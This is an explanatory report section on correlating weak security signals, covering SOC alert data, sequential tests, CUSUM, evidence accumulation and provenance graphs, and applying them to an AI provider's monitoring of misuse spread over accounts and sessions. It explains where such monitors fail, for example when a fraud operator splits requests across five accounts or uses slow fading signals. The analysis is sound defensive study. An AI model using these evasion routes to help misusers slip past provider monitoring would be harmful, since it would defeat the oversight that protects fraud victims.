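The Illinois centre's network detector issued 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the last 19 months of that period by cause. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, like the company scan in the example.

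| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

An automatic system handled 45% of these alerts, mostly by blocking the address responsible. That left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. The true number of alerts from successful attacks may be higher, since the unknown group could include attacks the team missed.

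Even the 0.01% gives too favourable a picture of quiet attacks, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts came from one noisy intrusion. The intruder got into a server through a database account with no password, and the detector flagged the intrusion only when the server began scanning other machines two minutes later. An analyst cut the server off after about three and a half hours. About a month earlier, the intruder's address had scanned the centre's machines on five days and triggered five alerts. A system that kept alerts for a month could have joined them. Activity on five days would have been somewhat unusual, since three quarters of the attacking addresses were active on only one day, but the centre had blocked more than 700,000 attacking addresses.

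Joining alerts cannot reveal an attack that triggers none. Four of the eleven successful attacks during the four years produced no alert that revealed them. The intruders stole a small amount of data, sent a few phishing emails or installed a program to mine cryptocurrency. The centre learned of these attacks from account owners or other outside sources.

Merging can also destroy evidence. The detector saved space by recording a scan of many machines as one alert without the list of targets. The researchers could identify a target for only about half of the 14.4 million alerts until they searched the much larger connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years. Valdes and Skinner's alert groups keep a reference to every original alert, so an analyst can still examine each one.

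A few causes produce much of the overload. At the Illinois centre, more than nine in ten benign triggers came from security firms hired to test the network, failures of the logging system, or partners' websites on the centre's machines. Removing such a cause, or writing an exception for it, is far more efficient than judging its alerts one by one. But finding the causes took extensive work by people who knew the centre, and the data comes from a single, unusually open network.

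The title *99% False Positives* comes from one analyst's estimate, which referred mostly to benign triggers. In the survey, one participant reported that about one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another put it at 50 in 200. An interviewee described a client that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale triggers an alert. The team cannot switch the rule off without missing real attacks.

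More recent surveys report similar trouble. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of teams cannot keep up, and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. In a survey by SANS (2026), a training organisation for security staff, practitioners complain of too many alerts that do not connect. That survey covered 444 practitioners and 69 executives, according to Security MEA's *24% of Cyber Leaders Cite Visibility Gaps as Top SOC Challenge*. Storing everything in a SIEM does not by itself solve the problem. In SANS (2025), 42% of centres put all their incoming data into one, often without a plan for retrieving it. These surveys all rely on respondents' own accounts rather than measurements like those from Illinois.

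### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days between an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had gotten jobs inside companies.

Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and heard from an outside party in 34%. In the other 14%, the intruders announced themselves, as ransomware groups often do to demand payment. These announcements lower the median even if detection has not improved.

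The figures cover only intrusions that someone discovered and Mandiant then investigated, so they probably understate how long the most careful intruders go undetected. They also do not show which detection methods worked. Mandiant advises security teams to spend less effort on individual alerts and more on correlating events. That may be good advice, but Mandiant sells security services, and the figures do not separate teams that followed it from teams that did not.

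The report does identify one clear limit on any method that joins events, which is how long the logs are kept. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days. By the time a team discovers such an intrusion, the organisation has usually deleted the records of how the intruder got in. Logs kept for 90 days would cover the six-week fraud project but not a campaign lasting a year.

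### What an AI provider could reuse

An AI provider's account records already contain some of the fields that these methods compare. If the three accounts in the fraud project used the same payment card, the provider could join them much as Valdes and Skinner joined scans from neighbouring addresses.

The requests themselves are harder to compare. An intrusion alert records what happened, to which machine and through which port. A request for the text of an email has no such fields, so a model would have to add them, for example by labelling each request's purpose and target. If each label had a 90% chance of being right, and the mistakes were independent, all four labels in the fraud project would be right only 66% of the time. The purpose label would probably be right less than 90% of the time, because a bakery could use the same text as a fraudster.

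Prerequisites are also less useful for linking requests to a model. An intruder must gain access to a folder before changing a file in it, but the operator of the fraud project can request the page, the email text, the mailing code and the hosting in any order, because the model can produce each one without the others. The method should work better for AI agents that operate on real networks. Their sessions contain commands and results, and a later command often depends on what an earlier one achieved.

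A more basic problem is that these methods join alerts, and a fragment that looks harmless does not trigger one. The Illinois centre had the same problem during its four silent attacks. A provider could lower its threshold until fragments triggered alerts, but a service that flagged 1% of 100 million daily requests would produce a million alerts a day, nearly all false.

Risk-based alerting can make some use of such weak signals because people need to look only at accounts with high totals. A provider could add up a monitor's scores for each account in the same way. But people who send more requests would collect more points, as the file server did from its daily scan. The chemistry student who asks a hundred questions might well cross the threshold before the fraud operator who asks four.

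Security teams also need to know the organisation they protect. The Illinois centre could dismiss 2.7 million alerts because it had hired the firms responsible and knew their addresses. Centres that work for outside clients often know less, and one of their analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that "the more they share, the better a job we can do". An AI provider usually knows even less about its customers' business. It would need something like OpenAI's reviewed access programme to recognise an authorised security test as a benign trigger.

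### Seeing the plan in the prompt

Comparing a provider to a SIEM may underestimate what the provider can see. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, argues that a SIEM records events after they happen, whereas a prompt to an AI agent often reveals the intention first. If someone tells an agent to summarise a configuration file and send the summary to an outside address, the provider can see the plan and refuse before any data leaves.

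Azarafrooz expresses the argument as a chain, *G* → *P* → *A* → *L*, in which a goal leads to prompts, the prompts to actions, and the actions to logs. Each stage depends on the goal only through the stage before it. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

*I*(*G*; *P*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *A*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *L*)

where *I*(*G*; *P*) measures how much the prompts reveal about the goal. Under these assumptions, no analysis of the logs can recover more about the goal than the prompts already contained.

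The inequality holds even if the prompts reveal very little, as when a bakery and a fraudster send the same requests. Even when the information is there, a model may miss it. Azarafrooz, who works at a security company, gave a Claude model all the prompts from many sessions in order. Its recall fell by about half from a set of attacks mixed with harmless activity to a harder set in which individual sessions revealed less. The prompts were well within the model's length limit, so it had not run out of space. Each set had only 54 scenarios, including harmless ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

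The chain also leaves out what the operator does without the model, which in the fraud project includes putting the page online, sending the emails and collecting the passwords. These actions depend on the goal directly, as well as through the prompts, so the inequality does not apply to the records they leave. A victim's mail system or the hosting company may hold evidence of the fraud that is not in any prompt, and the AI provider would learn of it only if the victim or the hosting company reported it.

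## Adding up weak evidence over weeks and months

A provider that adds up a monitor's scores for each account has to decide how high a total justifies action. The right threshold depends on how strong the evidence from each score is and on how rare misuse is.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Suppose misusers hold ten of a provider's million accounts. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate per account would flag eight of them, along with about 10,000 harmless accounts, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. This happens because the base rate, which is how common misuse is among everything the detector examines, is so low. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only eight of the million accounts.

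Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through this problem for computer networks. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is correct:

*P*(*I*|*A*) = *P*(*I*) · *P*(*A*|*I*) / [*P*(*I*) · *P*(*A*|*I*) + *P*(¬*I*) · *P*(*A*|¬*I*)]

Here *I* means that a log record belongs to an intrusion, ¬*I* that it does not, and *A* that the detector raises an alarm. Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusive record and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are correct. Catching only 70% of the intrusive records lowers that figure to 58%. Catching all of them but raising a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. The detector's false alarm rate matters far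 more than the share of intrusive records it catches. Citing research on people who run power stations and factories, Axelsson suggested that most of them would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma: acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. Waiting can help a provider if an account keeps producing evidence.

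### Likelihood ratios and sequential tests

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the observation if the account belongs to a misuser, divided by its probability if the account is harmless. The detector above flags 80% of misusers and 1% of harmless accounts, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80.

The odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by its likelihood ratio. With ten misusers in a million accounts, the starting odds are about 1 to 100,000. One flag with a ratio of 80 raises them to 80 to 100,000. If the flags were independent, a second would raise the odds to 6,400 to 100,000, and a third to about 5 to 1.

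Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, multiplies the ratios as observations arrive and stops when the product crosses one of two thresholds. Crossing the upper threshold classifies the account as a misuser's, and crossing the lower one classifies it as harmless. For a recall of *β* and a false positive rate of *α*, the upper threshold is approximately *β*/*α* and the lower is approximately (1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*). With 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, they are 99 and about 0.01.

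The upper threshold limits false flags because every sequence of observations that reaches it is at least 99 times as probable for a misuser as for a harmless user. The test is therefore at least 99 times as likely to flag a misuser as a harmless user. Since the probability of flagging a misuser cannot exceed 1, the probability of flagging a harmless user cannot exceed 1/99, however many observations the test needs.

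If a provider ran a separate test on each account every day with a 1% false positive rate, and the results were independent, it would flag 97% of harmless accounts at least once within a year. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) avoids this with Ville's inequality. The evidence for each account starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by a factor after each response from the model. If that factor averages no more than 1 for harmless users, whatever came before, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. With a threshold of 100,000, a provider should expect to wrongly flag no more than ten of a million harmless accounts, however long it watches them.

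### Slow network scans

Security researchers used these ideas to detect slow network scans. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) explains that most earlier detectors counted how many machines an outside address contacted within a fixed time. Snort, a widely used detector, looked for five machines in 60 seconds. A slow enough scan never reaches such a limit.

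SPICE, a system by Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney, was an early attempt to find slower scans, including those spread over several addresses. It scores packets, the small units in which networks carry data, by how improbable their combinations of addresses and ports are. It collects packets over days or weeks and searches for clusters of related ones using simulated annealing, which tries many random rearrangements and gradually stops accepting those that make the clusters worse. This search takes a lot of computing. Hoagland (2003) agreed in a mailing-list post, *Re: slow scans?*, that slow scans were hard to detect and could be hard to define, and wrote that SPICE handled the difficulty of defining them by combining heuristics.

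Jung and colleagues developed a much simpler method, the threshold random walk, which applies Wald's test to each outside address. Someone scanning a network usually does not know which machines exist or what services they run, so most of their connections fail. The researchers assumed that 80% of a harmless visitor's connections succeed, but only 20% of a scanner's. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a success has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Three failures in a row multiply to 64 and four multiply to 256, so the fourth crosses the threshold of 99. The method counts connections to new machines rather than connections per minute, so slowing down does not help a scanner as long as the detector keeps its records.

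The average number of connections needed to recognize a scanner is approximately

*E*[*N*] = [*β* ln(*β*/*α*) + (1 − *β*) ln((1 − *β*)/(1 − *α*))] / [*θ*₁ ln(*θ*₁/*θ*₀) + (1 − *θ*₁) ln((1 − *θ*₁)/(1 − *θ*₀))]

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₀ are the success rates of scanners and harmless visitors. The top line is the average distance the logarithm of the product has to travel, and the bottom line is its average step. With the values above, the result is 5.4 connections. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time instead of 20%, it would be 11.8.

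The number of requests needed rises steeply as the behaviour of misusers and harmless users becomes more alike. If a monitor marks 12% of a misuser's requests as suspicious and 10% of a harmless user's, the same formula shows that the test would need about 2,100 requests from a misuser.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories. The table compares it with two existing detectors at the larger one, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The comparison leaves out worms and some other hostile traffic that Bro was not set up to analyse as scans. Recall is the share of scanning addresses that a detector flagged.

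| Detector | Recall | Precision | Average machines contacted before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

The researchers had no independent list of scanners, so they classed 692 of the 813 scanning addresses as hostile because at least 80% of the machines each one tried had not accepted its connection. That is almost the same evidence their method uses, and they call the argument "nearly circular". The comparison also leaves out addresses that contacted fewer than four machines, which is too few for the test to reach a decision. This excluded about nine in ten outside addresses at Berkeley.

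The method also benefited from a very high base rate of hostile addresses. Of the 16,914 addresses that contacted at least four machines, the researchers considered 83% hostile. The method wrongly flagged 33 of the 2,811 harmless ones, or 1.2%, and 99.8% of the addresses it flagged were hostile, counting all kinds of hostile traffic. If only one address in 100,000 had been hostile, the same error rates would have meant that fewer than 0.1% of flagged addresses were hostile. An AI provider would need a much higher threshold for flagging accounts, and therefore more evidence about each one.

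The assumed success rates can also become outdated. Alsaleh and van Oorschot returned to the method in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2011) because machines and services in many networks now come and go. A harmless visitor's connection may fail because a machine has gone offline. The likelihood ratio of a request to an AI model could similarly change when a new model attracts different users.

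### Accounts that change

Wald's test assumes that each account is either harmful or harmless throughout. The threshold random walk stops examining an address once it has classified it, and four successful connections are enough to classify an address as harmless. A provider that cleared accounts this way would miss an operator who started a campaign after a few weeks of ordinary use.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, is designed to detect a change. It adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

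*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

where *Z*ₜ is the logarithm of the latest ratio. In the scanning example, with logarithms to base 4, a failure adds 1 and a success subtracts 1. After five successes and then four failures, an ordinary sum stands at −1, but the CUSUM stands at 4. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the method to find a turning point in a model's reasoning, notes that *S*ₜ is the largest total over all possible starting points. Harmless activity before the start of a campaign therefore does not count in the operator's favour.

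*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to attacks that develop over the turns of a conversation. It converts a monitor's risk score *r* to log-odds, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), and subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations. The running total of these adjusted scores stays near zero in a harmless conversation and climbs during an attack. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM gives the shortest detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof applies to true likelihood ratios, but a monitor's log-odds are only a substitute for them.

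A harmless account will eventually trigger a false alarm, because a run of suspicious-looking fragments can occur by chance at any time. The average time before this happens depends on the threshold. If the provider raises an alarm when the ratios since the best starting point multiply to a million, a harmless account will go at least a million updates on average before a false alarm. With a million accounts, each updated once a day, that is at most about one false alarm a day. Ten fragments in a row, each with a ratio of 4, would reach this threshold.

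### One score for each suspect

Keeping every weak signal for months takes a lot of storage. Chivers, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Knowing Who to Watch*, proposed keeping a running score for each possible attacker and discarding the events behind it. They were looking for insiders, meaning employees or compromised machines that already have access to a network. Investigators can use a high score to decide whom to examine more closely, but it does not prove guilt.

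Each event has three properties: the probability *P*(*A*) that it is part of an attack, the set *C* of machines that might have caused it, and the probability *P*(*C*) that the true source is in that set. If *n* is the number of machines in *C* and *N* the number in the whole network, the score of each machine in *C* is multiplied by

Δ = [*P*(*A*) · *P*(*C*)/*n* + 1 − *P*(*A*)] / [*P*(*A*) · (1 − *P*(*C*))/(*N* − *n*) + 1 − *P*(*A*)]

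For example, if an event has a 7.6% chance of being an attack and investigators are certain which machine it came from, it multiplies that machine's score by 1.08. If an event has a 4.3% chance of being an attack and investigators know only that it came from one of 33 machines, it multiplies each machine's score by only 1.0014.

Chivers and colleagues tested the method in a simulated network of 3,000 machines over 10,000 minutes. Harmless activity caused about 150 false alarms a minute, while each of two attacking machines caused one event every ten minutes. One attacker shared a section of the network with 32 other machines. About 11 of its roughly 1,000 events could be traced to the machine itself, and the rest only to its section. The scores still clearly separated both attackers from their neighbours. A simple count of events failed to do this because it gave the highest totals to machines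 in the largest sections.

However, ordinary machines caused an average of one event every twenty minutes, and each attacking machine caused them twice as often. Chivers and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker whose events match everyone else's can avoid detection. Someone who splits a project across sessions and accounts comes close to matching ordinary users in this way.

Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak alerts from a real company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model found all 592 attacks with only two false positives. This suggests that weak signals can be very informative when combined, provided they trigger alerts.

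Storing one score per account would also let an AI provider delete conversations sooner. If the provider later learned that two accounts belonged together, it could combine their scores. But unless it had also kept the text, it could not check whether the requests were part of one project or show a reviewer what had raised the score.

### Ten fragments in one account or five

An earlier version of the method, by Chivers, Nobles and colleagues (2009), in *Accumulating Evidence of Insider Attacks*, puts the calculation in a form that suits a split project. After several independent events, the probability that an account belongs to an attacker is

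*P*(*H*|*x*, …, *y*) = Δₓ · … · Δᵧ · *P*(*H*) / [Δₓ · … · Δᵧ · *P*(*H*) + 1 − *P*(*H*)]

where *P*(*H*) is the probability before the events and each Δ is the factor for one event. In terms of odds, this means multiplying the starting odds by all the factors. Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 100,000 and each fragment is four times as likely to come from a misuser as from a harmless user.

| Fragments in the account | Combined ratio | Odds that the account belongs to a misuser |
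|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 to 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 to 100,000 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 to 100,000 |
| 8 | 65,536 | About 2 to 3 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | About 10 to 1 |

If an operator makes ten such requests from one account, the provider has good reason to investigate. If the operator instead spreads them over five accounts, two on each, the odds that any one account belongs to a misuser are only 16 to 100,000. A provider that investigated every account with those odds would examine about 6,250 harmless accounts for each misuser's account. If it knew that one operator held all five accounts, it could multiply all ten ratios, and the odds would again be about 10 to 1.

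The fraud project has only four fragments. Even if they were all in one account, the odds of misuse would be about 1 to 390. For even odds, each fragment would have to be about 18 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an ordinary user. Waiting doesn't help if the project is already complete. The provider would need more informative signals, such as a model's judgement of how the four pieces fit together.

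### Harmless requests as evidence of innocence

The calculation so far leaves out the account's other requests. Suppose that requests resembling fragments make up 1% of a misuser's requests and 0.25% of a harmless user's. Each of these requests still has a ratio of 4. But each of the remaining requests is slight evidence that the user is harmless, with a ratio of 99/99.75, or about 0.992.

One ordinary request hardly matters, but 990 of them dilute the evidence and reduce the combined likelihood ratio by a factor of about 1,750. For an account with ten fragments among 1,000 requests, the odds of misuse are therefore roughly 600 to 100,000 instead of 10 to 1. This reduction is reasonable because a harmless person who sends 1,000 requests will make two or three that resemble fragments. Ten is unusual, but some harmless people among a million accounts will make that many.

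A detector can reduce the effect in several ways, but each has a drawback. The monitor in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* never multiplies its evidence by less than 0.5 in one update, so a single harmless response can at most halve the evidence, but hundreds of them can still lower it much further. Jung and colleagues suggest giving less weight to successful connections that do not fit the habits of legitimate visitors, which requires a model of those habits. Harmless requests do not offset the suspicious ones in Brown and colleagues' buffer, but heavy users have more chances to fill the buffer with false alarms.

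Averaging the scores would be worse. If ten requests score 0.9 and 990 score 0.1, the average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 of an account with no fragments. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) therefore argues that repeated signals should add up. It describes Bayesian updating as moving steadily towards suspicion, but that is true only if the detector never counts a harmless request as evidence of innocence.

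### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying ratios is valid only if the signals are independent both among misusers and among other users. Chivers and colleagues give the example of a known attack on a machine followed by a download of malicious software. Because the second event is almost a consequence of the first, they recommend treating the pair as one event with a higher probability of being an attack.

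A user's job or interests can link requests they make to an AI model weeks apart. Suppose that one harmless user in 1,000 is a chemist, security tester or novelist whose requests resemble fragments as often as a misuser's do. In a million accounts, about 1,000 such people could produce the same ten requests as the ten misusers. The odds that an account with those requests belongs to a misuser are then about 1 to 100. More requests of the same kind do not separate the misusers from the specialists, so the odds stay there and the combined ratio cannot rise above 1,000.

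The threshold random walk had the same problem. Of its 33 false positives at Berkeley, 29 were web crawlers, which visit sites automatically, or proxies, which pass on traffic from many people. Watching the crawlers for longer would not have cleared them, because they really were scanning the network.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, the sequential test's guarantee applies to an average over the prompts that researchers used to set the monitor's false alarm rate, so it doesn't protect a person whose prompts are consistently unlike that average. The monitor's mistakes may also have a common cause. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that language models' errors are correlated, so a model that misunderstands one request from a chemist may well misunderstand the next nine. Asking a second model for its opinion adds less evidence than an independent check would.

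### Scores that fade

Many systems let old evidence fade, so that a few unrelated alarms over several years do not make someone a suspect. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes one such score for users and machines. Each new signal changes the risk *r* to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

where *w* is the weight of the signal, which is lower for rules that fire often. The risk then halves every six hours. The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals support it or a single signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

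Suppose each signal has a weight of 0.3. Four signals in quick succession raise the risk to 0.76, which is enough for an alert if at least two of them are different. If the same signals arrive once a day, each fades to a sixteenth of its strength before the next arrives, and the risk never rises above about 0.31. The fraud operator's requests are one or two weeks apart, so the first would have almost completely faded by the time the second arrived.

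A half-life of 90 days would preserve 72% of a signal over the six weeks of the fraud project. But a 90-day half-life is 360 times as long as a six-hour one, so a simple running total would also accumulate about 360 times as much harmless background. Subtracting the average background helps, but random variation around the average remains, and it also grows with the half-life. A provider could use a short half-life for sudden attacks and a long one for slow campaigns, but using both would add a second source of false alarms.

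### Too many possible groups

The five-account example returned to odds of 10 to 1 because the provider knew which accounts belonged together. If the provider has to search for them, groups of harmless accounts can look suspicious by coincidence. If 5,000 harmless accounts each contain two requests that resemble fragments, they can form about 26 quadrillion groups of five, each with ten such requests. A combined ratio of about a million is too small to pick out the one group that belongs to a misuser.

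Jung and colleagues' method follows the successes and failures of a single address, so they leave scans from several addresses for future work. They suggest that a later stage might combine addresses that look slightly suspicious. That stage would have to search the same enormous number of possible groups unless something else narrowed them down.

A linking key such as a payment card can provide that limit. If cards sorted the million accounts into 200,000 groups of five, the provider would have only 200,000 totals to check. An imperfect key can still help, but uncertainty about the links weakens the evidence. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the five accounts belonged to one operator, the odds would fall from 10 to 1 to about even. In Chivers and colleagues' formula, an event is no longer useful as evidence when *n*/*P*(*C*) reaches *N*, meaning that its possible sources effectively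 include the whole population.

If the provider has no such key, it can look for accounts whose requests seem to fit together, but it then has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it groups five accounts because their requests would together make a complete fraud, it can't also treat that fit as independent evidence against them. It has to estimate how often a search through a million harmless accounts would find an equally good fit by chance.

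## Reconstructing an intrusion as a graph of causes

A computer's log can sometimes show that events are connected rather than coincidental. If one program wrote a file and another program ran it, the two events are connected even if they happened three weeks apart and look nothing alike, though the connection may be harmless.

### Possible attacks and actual ones

Security researchers use two kinds of graph that are easy to confuse. An attack graph shows what an intruder could do in a network, and a team can draw it before anyone attacks. A provenance graph records what has already happened, linking each process, file or connection to the ones it gave rise to.

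*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) presents a program that draws attack graphs automatically. A graph is written (*S*, *τ*, *S*₀, *S*ₛ), where *S* is the set of states the network can be in, *τ* the steps between states, *S*₀ the starting states, and *S*ₛ the states where the intruder has succeeded. An attack is any path from *S*₀ to *S*ₛ. Each step has preconditions and effects, much like the descriptions that Cuppens and Miège used to join alerts.

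The example network has two machines behind a firewall. A detector watches their traffic with the internet but not the traffic between them. The intruder starts outside and wants full control of the machine that runs a database. The program considers every sequence of four kinds of step and keeps those that reach the goal without triggering an alarm. The team can use the resulting map to see where another detector would help most. A further analysis finds a minimal set of steps the team could block to make every route fail.

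Such maps can cover large networks. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) analysed networks of thousands of machines in seconds, once the information had been collected. But a map is only as complete as its list of machines, weaknesses and steps. An AI provider cannot list every harmful project and every way of dividing it, so its map would cover only the projects that someone had thought of, and would not show whether anyone was carrying them out.

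### Tracing backwards from an alert

Provenance graphs start from the operating system's log. In *Are we there yet?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) describe each logged event as a subject, an operation and an object, such as "web server, write, error log". Processes, files and network connections become the nodes of the graph. Each operation becomes an arrow in the direction that data or control flows, so an arrow runs from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it. According to Dong and colleagues, the earliest attempt to investigate intrusions this way was BackTracker, a 2003 tool that starts from a suspicious event and works backwards to everything that could have affected it.

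Suppose the file server in the earlier example logged these events on the night of the intrusion:

| Time | Event | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 01:10 | The backup program reads the payroll file | Payroll file → backup program |
| 01:15 | The file-sharing service receives data from address B | Address B → file-sharing service |
| 01:20 | The file-sharing service writes a script | File-sharing service → script |
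| 01:25 | The scheduler reads the script | Script → scheduler |
| 01:27 | The backup program writes its report | Backup program → report |
| 01:30 | The scheduler changes the login file | Scheduler → login file |
| 01:35 | The scheduler reads a settings file | Settings file → scheduler |

The analyst starts with the login file at 01:30. The scheduler changed it, so the program looks for anything that reached the scheduler before then. It finds the script but ignores the settings file, which the scheduler read afterwards. The file-sharing service wrote the script at 01:20, after receiving data from address B. The trace therefore contains four of the seven events and ends at the intruder's address. It excludes the two backup events because nothing flowed from them to the login file.

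An analyst can also trace forwards. Starting from address B, the program would find the script, the scheduler and the login file, along with anything the scheduler changed later. This helps the team work out what to repair.

### When everything seems to depend on everything

The example is simple because the log starts at 01:10. In practice, the file-sharing service has probably been running for weeks, and every employee who used it has sent it data. The log does not show which data went into the script, so a program that must not miss a cause has to include all of it. If a process receives *m* inputs and then writes *n* outputs, there are *m* × *n* possible links. A service with 200 earlier inputs and 1,000 later outputs has 200,000 possible links, even if each output came from a single input. This problem is called dependency explosion.

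Hassan, Guo and colleagues describe this problem in *NODOZE*, where they simulated a ransomware attack at NEC Labs America. A front-desk employee downloaded a malicious file through a web browser, and a technician later downloaded a diagnostic tool to the same computer. Since the graph treated the browser as a single node, an analyst could not tell which website had supplied which file. The laboratory's detector raised more than 100 alerts that day, only one of which concerned the attack, and the graphs behind the alerts averaged about 2,000 nodes. Other researchers had tried to split long-running programs into separate units of work, but this usually means modifying the programs, which a company often cannot do with commercial software.

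NoDoze instead looks for rare chains of events. It counts how often each kind of event has happened in the organisation and gives rare events high scores. It then spreads the scores along the graph, so an ordinary event gets a higher score if a suspicious process caused it. The malicious program and the diagnostic tool both made an unusual connection to another machine, but only the malicious program's was part of a chain of rare events, since the diagnostic tool was doing routine maintenance.

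Hassan and colleagues tested the method on 364 alerts from five days of activity, including 50 from staged attacks. It ranked the real alerts above the false alarms, and they estimated that a cutoff would remove 84% of the false alarms. That would leave about 50 false alarms and the 50 real alerts, for a precision of about 50%. But nearly one in seven of the original alerts was real, compared with about one in 10,000 at the Illinois centre.

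### How HOLMES scores a campaign

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) uses the graph to detect an attack while it is in progress. It is based on the idea that intruders change their tools but still have to go through much the same stages, and that data must flow from one stage to the next. For example, an intruder has to find secret files before sending them out.

The system begins by matching events to techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, which listed nearly 200 at the time. Most of the system's rules describe one event and what must have happened before it. The system rates reading data from an unknown internet address as low severity. It rates running a file as critical, but only if data from such an address could have reached the file. Sending data out counts as a leak only if the data flow connects it to an earlier break-in and to a search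 for sensitive information.

To limit dependency explosion, HOLMES estimates how much control an intruder would have over each flow. For a path *f* through the graph, it finds the smallest set of processes such that every process on the path either belongs to the set or descends from a member of it. If |*AC*(*f*)| is the size of that set, the path factor between two nodes is

path factor(*N*₁, *N*₂) = min |*AC*(*f*)|

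where the minimum is over all paths *f* from *N*₁ to *N*₂. This is roughly the number of programs that an intruder would have to take over to control the whole flow. If a hijacked web server starts a command shell, the factor is 1. If the web server writes to an error log and an administrator's unrelated program reads the log, the factor is 2. Milajerdi and colleagues accepted factors up to 3, so HOLMES could keep a few weak links but not a long series of them.

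HOLMES also learns which matches occur in normal use and ignores them, unless much more data flows than usual. A web server normally reads the password file once, when it starts. If it later reads the file again, the extra data can reveal an intrusion that a simple exception would have hidden.

The system then sorts the connected techniques into seven stages. For each stage it takes only the most severe technique, worth 2 for low severity, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no technique is worth 1. The score is the weighted product

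score = *S*₁^*w*₁ × *S*₂^*w*₂ × … × *S*₇^*w*₇

where *S*ᵢ is the value for stage *i* and *w*ᵢ = (10 + *i*)/10, so later stages count slightly more. In one test attack, a user visited a malicious website with a vulnerable browser:

| Stage | Most severe technique | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial break-in | Running a file from an untrusted source | 10 | 1.1 |
| Foothold | Opening a command shell | 6 | 1.2 |
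| Gaining more privileges | None | 1 | 1.3 |
| Exploring the machine | Running sensitive commands | 8 | 1.4 |
| Moving to other machines | None | 1 | 1.5 |
| Completing the mission | Sending out sensitive data | 8 | 1.6 |
| Removing traces | Deleting the downloaded file | 6 | 1.7 |

The product is about 1.16 million. A single read from an unknown address scores only 2^1.1, or about 2.1, and at least half of the graphs in the tests had that score. Repeating a technique does not raise the score, so a daily scan cannot push a machine over the threshold, as it can in risk-based alerting. A high score requires connected techniques in several stages.

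The main test used data from Transparent Computing, a DARPA programme in which a professional team attacked machines that were also doing ordinary work. The data covered nine attacks on seven machines over 20 days, and the attacks made up less than 0.001% of it. The highest score for harmless activity was 338. The lowest-scoring attack, which was incomplete and did no damage, scored 608, and the other eight scored at least 25,000. Any threshold between 338 and 608 would have separated the attacks from the harmless activity, but the researchers found that range using the same attacks.

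They therefore ran a two-week live test without knowing what attacks were planned, using a threshold of 1,378 fixed in advance. They observed no missed attacks, but administrators who logged in from unfamiliar addresses caused some false alarms. Two further weeks of harmless activity caused no false alarms. However, the higher threshold would have missed the incomplete attack from the first test.

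HOLMES links events by the flow of information between them, so waiting doesn't help an intruder as long as the system still has the graph. In tests by Milajerdi and colleagues, it used less than five bytes of memory per event. At ten million events a day, that is up to 50 megabytes per machine per day, or 4.5 gigabytes over 90 days, though none of their tests lasted that long.

### Learning what is normal

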